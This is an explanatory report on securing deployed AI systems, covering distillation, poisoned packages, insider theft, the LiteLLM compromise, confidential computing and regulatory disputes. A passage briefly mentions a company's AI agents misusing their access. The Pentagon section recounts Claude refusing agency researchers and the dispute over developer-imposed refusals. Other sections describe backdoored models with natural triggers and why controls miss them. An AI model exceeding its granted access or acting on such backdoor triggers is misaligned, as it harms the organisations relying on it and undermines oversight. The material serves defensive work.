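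Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods cut harvested data by 90 to 99%. The methods include controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage filter, and charging abusers for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the filter's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a customer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day might have up to ten refused.

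A 99% cut to a campaign of 16 million exchanges would still leave 160,000, slightly more than the whole DeepSeek operation. Paying customers also still receive the final answers, and a competitor can train on them.

Extraction poses little risk to most organisations that deploy AI. The hospital's open-weight model is free to download, so copying it through queries would be pointless. But if the hospital fine-tunes the model on patient notes, its answers could reveal private data.

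### The same controls against a poisoned package and a backdoored model

Suppose the software firm has all of these controls in place, and one of its coding agents installs a poisoned package. The firewall blocks connections that outsiders start, but here a machine inside the firm starts the connection and receives the package in reply. The engineer logged in with a hardware key that morning, so the package's code runs in a session that has already passed the strongest login check. The server is fully patched, but the malicious release may have arrived as the latest patch. The public API's rate limits and filters do nothing, because the package never passes through the API or the model's prompt.

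Most of the firm's external defences have not checked the package, because they screen people and requests coming in from outside and the firm fetched the package itself. The malware may not encounter a control until it tries to send out the engineer's credentials and reaches the outbound allow-list.

A backdoored model enters in the same way, but more of the controls can apply later because something has to supply its trigger. If the trigger is a secret phrase that an attacker must submit, closing the public endpoint or requiring a login reduces the number of people who can use it. Those controls do not stop a trigger that occurs naturally, such as the 2026 date in the SilentCall experiment. An input filter is unlikely to help in either case, because an ordinary phrase or date contains no instruction to detect.

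| Control | Where it sits | Against a poisoned package | Against a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed services | Between the internet and the firm's servers | None; the firm fetches the package | Fewer people can send a trigger |
| Strong authentication | At the login | None; the code runs in a valid session | Fewer people can send a trigger |
| Patching | On installed software | May install the package, or later replace it | None; the weights stay the same |
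| Rate and account limits | At the public API | None | Slow attempts to guess a trigger, but one correct request is enough |
| Input filter | Before text reaches the model | None | Little, if the trigger looks ordinary |
| Limits on agent permissions | Between the agent and its tools | Help if the package runs under the same limits | Restrict what the triggered model can do |
| Outbound allow-list | Between the firm's machines and the internet | Blocks theft to unlisted addresses | Blocks theft to unlisted addresses |

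### Two limits that help against both threats

The last two controls work against both threats because they don't depend on how the attacker got in. If an agent can read only one customer's account, a hostile ticket or a backdoor in its weights can expose only that account. An outbound allow-list blocks connections to unlisted addresses, whether an intruder or a malicious package makes them.

If the firm enforces the permission limits only in the agent's own software, a malicious package on the same machine can ignore them and use the engineer's account directly. The firm should therefore run the agent and install its packages under a separate account with few permissions, on a machine that holds no other credentials. It should enforce the outbound rule on the network, outside the machine the rule restricts, so that malware with administrator rights on that machine can't switch the rule off.

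A public chatbot has to reply to its users, and neither limit stops data from leaving in those replies. An attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger could send it through the chat window and read stolen data in the answer, without the model contacting an unlisted address. The operator can reduce that loss only by controlling what the model can read during the conversation. If the model can look up only the current customer's records, the attacker gets only what that account could already see.

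## Controls against insiders and what they miss

An insider already has the access that boundary controls deny to outsiders. Suppose a clinician uses the summarising model to look up a neighbour's records. The clinician is using a hospital laptop on the hospital's network and has logged in with a hardware key. The firewall, the device check and the login all work correctly and let the request through, because they check only whether the clinician is allowed in, not whether the clinician has a reason to see that record.

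Controls against insiders therefore have to apply after the login, between an authorised account and whatever it can reach.

### Malice, carelessness and stolen credentials

A malicious insider intends harm, often knows roughly what the organisation monitors, and can plan around it. A careless insider breaks a rule by mistake or for convenience and usually doesn't hide it. In Verizon's data from leak-detection tools, using unapproved AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action in 2025. Employees submitted source code to these services more often than any other type of data. Using them can also breach a contract or privacy law. An on-screen warning or an approved alternative might prevent much of this, but neither would stop an insider who intends to steal data.

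An outsider with an employee's credentials looks like an insider in the logs. Fireworks AI, a platform that hosts models, detected such an intrusion on 6 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the intruder used internal credentials to reach settings where platforms typically keep customers' passwords and keys. Stronger authentication might have kept the intruder out, but once a stolen credential works, only the insider controls are left. Unlike a real employee, such an intruder usually has no physical access to the office.

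A company's own AI agents can also misuse their access, as in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI models and Hugging Face, which Avcioglu (2026) reported.

| Control | Malicious insider | Careless insider | Outsider with stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Limits theft to what the job requires | Limits the size of a mistake | Limits theft to what the account can reach |
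| Two-person approval | Works unless two people collude | Gives a colleague a chance to notice | Works unless the intruder can copy both approvals |
| Protected logs | Link the theft to an account | Show what went where | Show the actions under the wrong person's name |
| Monitoring of bulk copying | Catches fast copying better than slow | Catches much of it, since nobody is hiding | Catches a hurried theft |
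| Prompt removal of access | Prevents theft after the person leaves | Little effect | Ends the intrusion if every stolen credential stops working |

### Least privilege and prompt removal of access

Least privilege for a model starts with separating permission to use it from permission to copy it. Applications need to send requests to the inference server, but hardly anyone needs to read the weights file. If 300 engineers at a hypothetical developer can read that file and only 10 need to, removing access for the other 290 cuts the number who could steal the weights by about 97%. It also leaves fewer accounts that an outsider could use to steal them.

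Permissions should expire as well. An engineer who needs the weights for a week of debugging can have access for that week and ask again if the work takes longer.

Least privilege can't stop someone from stealing files that their job requires them to access. These employees are also the most likely to know which files are valuable.

When an employee leaves, closing their main account may not be enough. Engineers create tokens, SSH keys and automated jobs that can keep working after the account is closed, so the organisation needs a list of these for each person. It should also remove access when someone changes jobs internally, which is easier to forget because the person still works there.

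Revoking stolen credentials quickly also limits the damage. Wiz, a cloud security company, traced two cases in which intruders took customers' AI keys from a hosting platform. Infobae reports that someone tested the keys 30 minutes after gaining access to them, but heavy use began only on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. Usage across the two cases came to more than $100,000 at list prices. Revoking the keys within a day would have prevented nearly all of it.

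### Two-person approval

Two-person approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as copying weights out of a secure store, changing the data a training job reads, or publishing a software release. The system holds the request until a second authorised person approves it, and it must reject approval from the requester.

As with approvals for an agent's actions, the approver needs to see exactly what will happen, which in this case includes the file's digest and destination. The rule should also cover few enough actions that people keep reading the requests.

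The benefit depends on how hard the second approval is to get. The chance that an attacker gets both is:

P = p · q

The chance that an attacker gets both approvals is P = pq, where p is the chance of getting the first and q is the chance of getting the second once the attacker has the first. If each has a 5% chance and the two are independent, P is 0.25%. But if one break-in can reach the passwords or tokens used for both approvals, q may be close to 1, which leaves P near 5%. The second approval then adds almost no protection, although the organisation's records will list two approvers for every release.

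The same formula applies to a dishonest employee, where q is the chance of finding an accomplice or a colleague's unlocked laptop.

### Logs and monitoring of copying

An administrator who can delete log entries can erase the evidence of their own theft. Machines should therefore send each entry straight to a separate system, run by different people, that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones.

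A hash chain makes tampering with a log easier to detect. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the hashes, so an independent person should keep a copy of the latest hash. The chain can't expose entries that a machine never sent, so an unexpected gap in a machine's logs should also trigger an alert.

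Logs can help stop a theft in progress only if a person or software reads them in time. Monitoring for bulk copying works well for large files because they take time to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it at 100 megabits a second takes more than three hours, and limiting transfers to unapproved destinations to 1 gigabyte a day would stretch that to 140 days.

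Such a limit gives little protection to anything small, like a chip design, a training recipe or a password. For those, the monitoring has to track who is copying files and where the files are going. This produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of 10,000 honest employees each month, investigators would have to look into 50 innocent people. They could start with anyone who had sent files to a personal account or had just resigned.

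### How confidential computing restrains a machine's operator

Whoever administers a server can usually read its memory, whatever permissions the applications enforce. Encrypting a model on disk doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights before it can run them. Confidential computing is meant to keep the operator out while the model is running. A typical design has five steps:

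1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The operator's own software can see only encrypted data.
2. The processor calculates a measurement, which is a hash of the code and settings that the virtual machine starts with.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, with an attestation key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The report also includes a random number from the customer, so the operator can't reuse an old report, and a public key belonging to the virtual machine.
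4. The customer verifies the signature, checks that the chip's firmware is up to date, and compares the measurement with the one for the approved software.
5. If everything matches, the customer uses the public key to send the virtual machine a secret key, which it uses to decrypt the weights or patient data.

Models usually run on graphics chips, which need their own protected mode and attestation. The main processor and the graphics chip must also encrypt the data passing between them. The measurement may not cover a weights file that loads later, so the approved code should check the file's digest before using it.

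These protections are much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The first, Battering RAM, used about $50 of parts on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. The board behaved normally while the machine started, then secretly redirected the processor to different memory addresses. WireTap, also on DDR4, recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX system. TEE.fail worked on newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. It recovered attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine and could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips.

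All three attacks exploit a design choice that keeps memory encryption fast. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an attacker can recognise repeated values or put old ones back.

A stolen attestation key is especially damaging because an operator can use it to forge the report in the third step. The customer would then send its secrets to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD do not design their products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

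Confidential computing works best against administrators who log in remotely and can't enter the data centre. The provider still needs locked racks, cameras and two people present for maintenance. A customer who rents from an unknown company gets much less assurance, because the people with a motive to read the data may also control physical access to the servers.

Even with perfect hardware, confidential computing would run a compromised model. Attestation shows that the machine is running the software the customer approved. If the hospital approved a backdoored model, the digest would match, and the processor would protect the backdoored weights just as it would clean ones. The encryption can also stop the operator's security tools from inspecting a malicious program inside the virtual machine. Confidential computing does not restrain an authorised user either, because that user still receives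 the model's answers in readable form.

### The Linwei Ding case at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software that helped graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently. The job required access to confidential information about Google's data centres and the software that runs them. The first indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), describes fairly thorough controls. Google restricted the most sensitive documents to employees whose work involved them, required two-factor authentication, logged file transfers to outside storage, and compared login locations with where employees had used their badges.

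Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. The US Department of Justice put the number at more than 500 in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one. He copied the contents into another application on his company laptop, saved them as new files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. During this period a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and by the end of May 2023 he had also founded an AI company in China. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

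Google didn't discover these uploads until about 29 December 2023, 19 months after they began and nearly eight months after they ended. It had an earlier chance to find them when it noticed that Ding had uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies. He resigned on 26 December.

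Information from outside the monitoring system exposed Ding. Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of his own company at an investor conference in Beijing in November. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. The badge record showed only that somebody had used Ding's badge, but camera footage showed another employee scanning it at the office entrance while he was in China.

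Google's logs contained the evidence throughout, but the copying may have been too slow to stand out. Five hundred files over 346 days averages about 1.4 a day, and 1,000 files is still fewer than three a day. An alert for 100 files in one day could easily miss copying at that rate. A running total of everything an employee had sent to personal accounts over a year would have been more likely to catch it.

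A full search on 8 December would also have found the older files three weeks sooner. That could have mattered, because NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before leaving Google. An organisation that catches one unauthorised upload should search everything else the account has sent before accepting an explanation.

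A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

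On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

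The sentence came more than four years after the first upload. A company that relies on the threat of prosecution to deter insiders should not expect punishment to be quick or severe.

### The October 2026 LiteLLM compromise

Ding abused access that his employer had given him. In LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026, an outsider got past several controls of the kind that also restrain insiders, and there is no sign that anyone at the company was dishonest.

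LiteLLM had tightened its release process after the March attack. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account, locked to a device in the company's office, had to approve it. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain how an attacker nevertheless published a malicious version. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the timeline:

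1. On 27 May, a configuration file containing a master key went into a public repository. The key opened a platform that LiteLLM used to run AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. It belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository.
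3. That evening, the attacker used this access to steal the tokens of two engineers.
4. In the week of 21 October, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule so that it could publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release.
5. On 21 October, the attacker overrode the protection on the release code and redirected the pipeline to a lookalike repository. The attacker then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.
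6. About 15 minutes after the malicious version appeared, the attacker deleted the records of the release jobs.

The release formally met the two-person rule because two accounts took part, but one person held both approvals. GitHub treats anyone who presents a valid copy of a token as its owner. In the earlier formula, q was close to 1, because the access that came with the first token was enough to steal the others.

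The office device would have been harder to defeat because an attacker can't copy a physical object over the internet. It might still not have been enough, because the attacker had owner-level access for 11 days and had already overridden one protection. If that access also allowed changes to the approval rule, the attacker could have relaxed the rule without LiteLLM's help. The rule should therefore be stored where no release account can edit it, and any change to it should itself need two approvals.

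The attack also came only days after LiteLLM relaxed the rule. The timing may be a coincidence, but someone with access to every repository could have been waiting for the change.

A stronger version would give each approver a hardware key that requires a physical touch. Each approver would sign the release's digest, and the publishing system would reject the release without two valid signatures. Malware on an approver's laptop could still display a harmless release while requesting a signature for a malicious one, so the second approver should check the digest on a separate device.

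Simpler controls could have stopped the attack earlier. A master key that expired automatically after 90 days would have stopped working on 25 August. If the agents had used a service account that could only propose changes, the attacker would have gained far less from its token. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) quotes LiteLLM's conclusion that the incident shows the danger of "failing to rotate a potentially exposed key". The team's list of keys to revoke was useful, but somebody also needed to test that each old key no longer worked.

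Deleting the job records limited the logs available to investigators, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A copy of those records on a separate system would have survived.

### How LiteLLM's failure reached its customers

For LiteLLM's customers, the same event was a supply chain compromise. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malicious code collected cloud credentials, private keys and logins for AI tools, and it ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

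None of these customers could have revoked LiteLLM's master key or restored the rule about the office device. Their two-person approvals would have helped only if those approvals covered package updates and the approver had reason to distrust a new release from the genuine project. A lockfile that listed an older version or a three-day cooldown on new releases would have kept the malware out. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

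A signature check alone would have accepted the release, because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed it. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key, which leaves one fewer key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign whatever it built. The provenance was more useful in this case, because the container image's build records named the source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm". Software that compared the two names exactly would have rejected the image, though a person might well have missed the extra hyphen.

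Customers can ask a supplier how it approves releases, who can change that process, and how quickly it revokes exposed keys. They should also ask to be told when the process changes, since the answers can become outdated. A customer who asked LiteLLM in early October could have received an accurate description of the office device, but the device was no longer required by the time the malicious version came out.

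## Controls against regulatory non-compliance and what they miss

A regulator may fine an organisation or order it to stop using personal data, and a government customer may refuse it a contract, even if no attack has occurred. Security tools rarely warn of non-compliance because they are designed to detect unapproved access, and the organisation itself often approved the activity that broke the rules.

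### The Character.AI fine

On 3 July 2026, Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, fined the US company behind Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI-generated characters. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* describes several failures to inform users properly, none of which involved a break-in:

- The privacy notice was available only in English for more than a year after the service launched in Italian.
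- The company had a system for handling users' requests but did not adequately tell them about their right to object to the use of their data.
- Vague wording let Italian users believe that the company was already refining its models on their chats, when it had not yet begun to do so.

In the third case, the wording of the notice broke the rule even though the company had not used the chats in that way. No scanner would have found the problem, so someone who knew both the law and the company's training plans had to read the notice.

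The company has no office in the European Union. The Garante still applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because the company offered its service to people in Italy. The Garante had fined Luka, the US company behind the Replika chatbot, €5 million in April 2025, after finding that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no age checks.

Some infringements lead only to a reprimand. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on when to impose fines. According to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe*, minor infringements would generally not lead to a fine, but others would carry a strong presumption in favour of one. Regulators would also consider intent and negligence, so records of a genuine effort to comply could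 affect the outcome.

### Turning a duty into a technical requirement

The primary control against non-compliance is a list of duties, with evidence that the organisation meets each one. Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples must keep patient notes within certain countries. It could manage that duty in four steps:

1. Identify the duty. The hospital lists what data the model uses, where the data goes and which laws and contracts apply.
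2. Assign an owner. This should be a named person with the authority to change the system. A lawyer can interpret the rule but usually can't change a server's settings.
3. Write a requirement that someone can test. Here, storage and backups must use only servers in the approved countries, and a supplier's support staff elsewhere must not be able to open the notes.
4. Keep evidence. An automatic check can record the settings every day, along with any failure and how the owner fixed it.

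The third step can leave out part of the duty. GDPR also requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, so the hospital could keep all its notes in the right country, pass the location check every day, and still break the law by fine-tuning a model on them without one. The owner should go back to the original duty whenever the hospital uses the data for a new purpose.

Some regulatory duties depend more on a document than on a technical setting. Finbold's *GDPR fines hit €225 million in Q2 2026 despite strict regulations* (2026) reports a €2.68 million fine for the delivery company DPD Polska, which had no data processing agreement with its subcontractors. The largest fine that quarter was €100 million, for Ridetech International in the Netherlands, which lacked adequate safeguards for sending personal data outside the EU.

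### Four kinds of duty and their dates

The table applies the procedure to four kinds of duty, with their status on 5 December 2026.

| Duty | Status | Possible technical requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use and location of personal data (GDPR) | In force | Storage and backups only in approved countries | Daily settings checks, supplier agreements, recorded legal basis |
| Records and human oversight for high-risk AI (EU AI Act) | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Automatic logs, and a way for a person to override the system | The logs, and records of overrides |
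| Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents (EU Cyber Resilience Act) | In force since 11 September 2026 | Alerts that reach someone able to file a report within 24 hours | Timed alerts, reports and practice runs |
| Limits on permitted suppliers (US procurement) | Depends on the contract | No access to the barred supplier's products in work on that contract | Inventory, and proof of separation from other work |

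The AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Articles 12 and 14 require these systems to record events automatically and allow a person to oversee them. Article 26 requires organisations that use them to assign competent people to this oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures.

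The National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the amendment as a general pause. Two other sets of rules took effect on 2 December 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The law firm VdA gives the same date for providers' duty to mark AI-generated content.

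GDPR already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone when they seriously affect someone. Karatzas & Partners' *Data Protection, AI & Cybersecurity Brief* (2026) lists an €824.99 million Dutch fine for Uber over automated decisions. A company that delays human oversight until December 2027 could therefore violate GDPR before then.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The same first two deadlines apply to severe incidents affecting a product's security. The Act's main security requirements take effect after these reporting duties, on 11 December 2027.

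If the software firm with coding agents sells its product in the EU and learns of such a flaw at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the early warning is due by 6 p.m. on Saturday. The firm needs someone on call who can file the report, and an inventory that shows which products contain the flawed component. The hospital, as a customer, doesn't have this duty, but under GDPR it normally has 72 hours to report a breach of patients' data.

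### Unapproved AI as a legal exposure

Staff can put an organisation in breach by using a tool it never approved. Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* describes a case from Ireland's data protection regulator in which an employee of a financial services firm uploaded 32 CVs to a free AI tool. The firm had no data processing agreement with the tool's provider and no internal rules on AI use. The regulator stressed the need for clear policies and staff training.

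Under GDPR, a company needs a contract with any supplier that processes personal data on its behalf. An employee who opens a free account accepts the provider's consumer terms, which usually don't meet that requirement. The company may also be unable to find or delete the data later, because only the employee can log in to the account.

This exposure is common. Verizon found that 67% of people using AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. The share of employees who regularly used AI on those devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. At a company of 1,000 people with both rates, if regular users were as likely as other users to use non-corporate accounts, about 300 employees would regularly use AI through accounts the company didn't control.

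The company can offer an approved AI tool with a suitable contract and block other AI services on its own devices. An employee can still photograph a document with a phone and upload it.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

US procurement law can make a supplier unusable even if its product works and nobody has tampered with it. In March 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute about permitted uses of its Claude models.

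The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history. Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. Formal decisions under two laws followed within days.

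The government argued that it could not depend on a model that the developer might restrict. Its evidence, summarised in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. It also said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time, and that Anthropic could build unwanted behaviour into a future version of the model.

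Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It also presented evidence that it could not see, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new version before use. The refusals had come from the commercial version of Claude at a health agency, and Anthropic had worked with the government to resolve them. The company saw the designation as punishment for its public criticism.

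Two courts reached opposite results, partly because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was the designation retaliation? | Yes | No, it followed from a contract dispute |
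| Result | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld by two judges to one |

The appeals court's majority focused on the word "manipulate", which appears only in the second law's definition. It held that training a model to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating it. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words such as "sabotage" limit the law to hostile or deceptive acts.

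The different definitions explain why the designation could fail under one law and survive under the other, but not why the two courts drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from largely the same events. The California judge pointed out that the Pentagon wrote its risk assessment after Hegseth announced the result, and that a senior official told Anthropic the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety, and acted only when the contract talks failed.

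The majority's reading could cover many ordinary suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of an online software company, whose ability to cut off a customer for not paying might count as a risk of denying access.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling meant a law aimed at hostile foreign actors could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case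 because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in early December.

The Pentagon's worry about dependence has some technical basis, since whoever trains a model strongly influences what it will refuse to do. But this is true of every outside developer, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Nobody showed that Claude contained a backdoor or that anyone had tampered with it. For a defence contractor that uses Claude, the designation is therefore a compliance threat, and scanning the model or verifying its signature would not make it lawful to use.

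### What a customer can prepare

Customers may have little time to react. The federal personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its own departments 180 days. The California court later found many agencies' orders unlawful, but their staff had already been without access for a time.

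The order that survived is narrower than the original announcements. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that it applies only to Pentagon procurement, though its contract clause passes down to all subcontractors. The clause bars a contractor from providing or using Anthropic's products in performing the contract. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that contractors have no duty to remove the products until a Pentagon contracting officer directs it in writing, and that unrelated commercial work is not necessarily affected. It is still unclear whether the clause covers shared tools, such as accounting software with Claude built in.

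A contractor's inventory should therefore record which contract each model supports as well as where it runs. It also has to include tools with built-in models and the models subcontractors use. Before bidding, contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they will use a barred product, and they must report any use they discover during the contract. An engineer who uses Claude through a personal account for defence work could make the company's statement false without management knowing.

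Some customers have also asked contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and the wording of these requests varies. A contractor should compare each request with the actual clause before signing, because a promise covering the whole company is much harder to keep than one covering a single contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recommends leaving these exchanges to a few employees who know the subject well.

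The contractor also needs a replacement model that it has already tested. Suppose it has 12 applications built on Claude, and one team needs three weeks to move and retest each. The work would take 36 weeks, which is longer than 180 days (just under 26 weeks). Two teams could finish in 18 weeks. Testing the replacement in advance, with the same prompts the contractor uses to detect changes in its current model, would shorten the work. A gateway that connects to several providers also makes switching easier, but the LiteLLM attacks show that a gateway needs its own protection.

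### Why compliance is weak evidence of security

A product's legal status and its security can change independently. Before the designation, Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and Claude had approval at FedRAMP High, the top level of the US government's security scheme for unclassified cloud services. Neither approval kept Claude lawful for Pentagon work, and the later ban was not evidence that the approvals had been wrong.

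A passed audit is also limited evidence of compliance, because auditors usually examine a sample of records from one period. Suppose 2% of a hospital's user accounts have access they shouldn't. An auditor who checks 25 accounts at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of them. Even checking every account in March wouldn't detect one created in April.

Many legal requirements are also unrelated to how an attack works. The hospital may keep all its patient notes in the right country and have a signed agreement with every supplier. If one of its servers installs a poisoned package, the malware can still copy the notes to another continent within minutes. The daily location check would still pass because the storage settings would not change. An outbound allow-list could block the theft, but a hospital that met the duty only by choosing the right data centre would not have one.

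The theft could then lead to a fine, because GDPR requires appropriate security as well as lawful use. Finbold reports that the French telecoms company Free Mobile was fined €27 million and its parent €15 million over a major data breach. An organisation that treats compliance as paperwork can therefore end up both insecure and non-compliant.

The best argument for compliance work is that it funds things security teams also need. Managers who would refuse a security budget may approve the same spending when a law requires it. A contractor that lists every use of Claude in its Pentagon work can search that list when attackers compromise a supplier. Logs that a company keeps for the AI Act can help investigators reconstruct an attack. The 24-hour deadline in the Cyber Resilience Act gives a manufacturer a reason to staff its incident team at weekends.

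These benefits extend only to systems the law covers. Huwyler points out that the AI Act ranks systems by their harm to society, which differs from the risk to the organisation using them. The software firm's coding agents would not normally count as high-risk under the Act, even though the packages they install account for the firm's largest expected loss. An inventory built only for the Act would leave out the agents, so the firm should add them itself.

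## Choosing an architecture for the dominant threat

Where an organisation runs its model determines which controls it can use. An organisation that rents a model through an API can't scan the weights, and one that runs it on its own isolated hardware has to handle the patching itself. Moving from one arrangement to another usually reduces one threat but means relying on another supplier, giving more insiders access or accepting delays.

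### Five architectures compared

With a hosted model, the provider runs everything and the customer sends requests through an API. In a private cloud, the customer runs the model on rented machines in an environment closed to the provider's other customers. Confidential computing adds encrypted memory and proof of which code is running. An organisation can also run the model on its own servers, which may be air-gapped, meaning they have no network path to the outside.

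| Architecture | External adversary | Insider | Supply chain compromise | Regulatory non-compliance | Updates and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model by API | No inference server to defend; stolen keys still work | Adds the provider's staff | Adds a provider that can change the model; removes weights files and inference software | Data leaves the organisation, so location and contract terms matter | Least work; retest when the model changes |
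| Private cloud | Customer must close and patch its own inference server | Adds the cloud company's administrators | Adds weights, inference software and the cloud company | Customer chooses the region but still needs a contract | Customer patches software; cloud company maintains hardware |
| Private cloud with confidential computing | Same as private cloud | Restrains the cloud company's remote administrators | Adds reliance on the chip maker's firmware and attestation | Helps to show who could read the data; location duties remain | Every approved update needs a new measurement |
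| Own servers | Same software to patch, plus firmware | Removes cloud staff; adds anyone who can reach the machines | Removes the cloud company; adds hardware suppliers | Location is easier to prove | Customer does everything |
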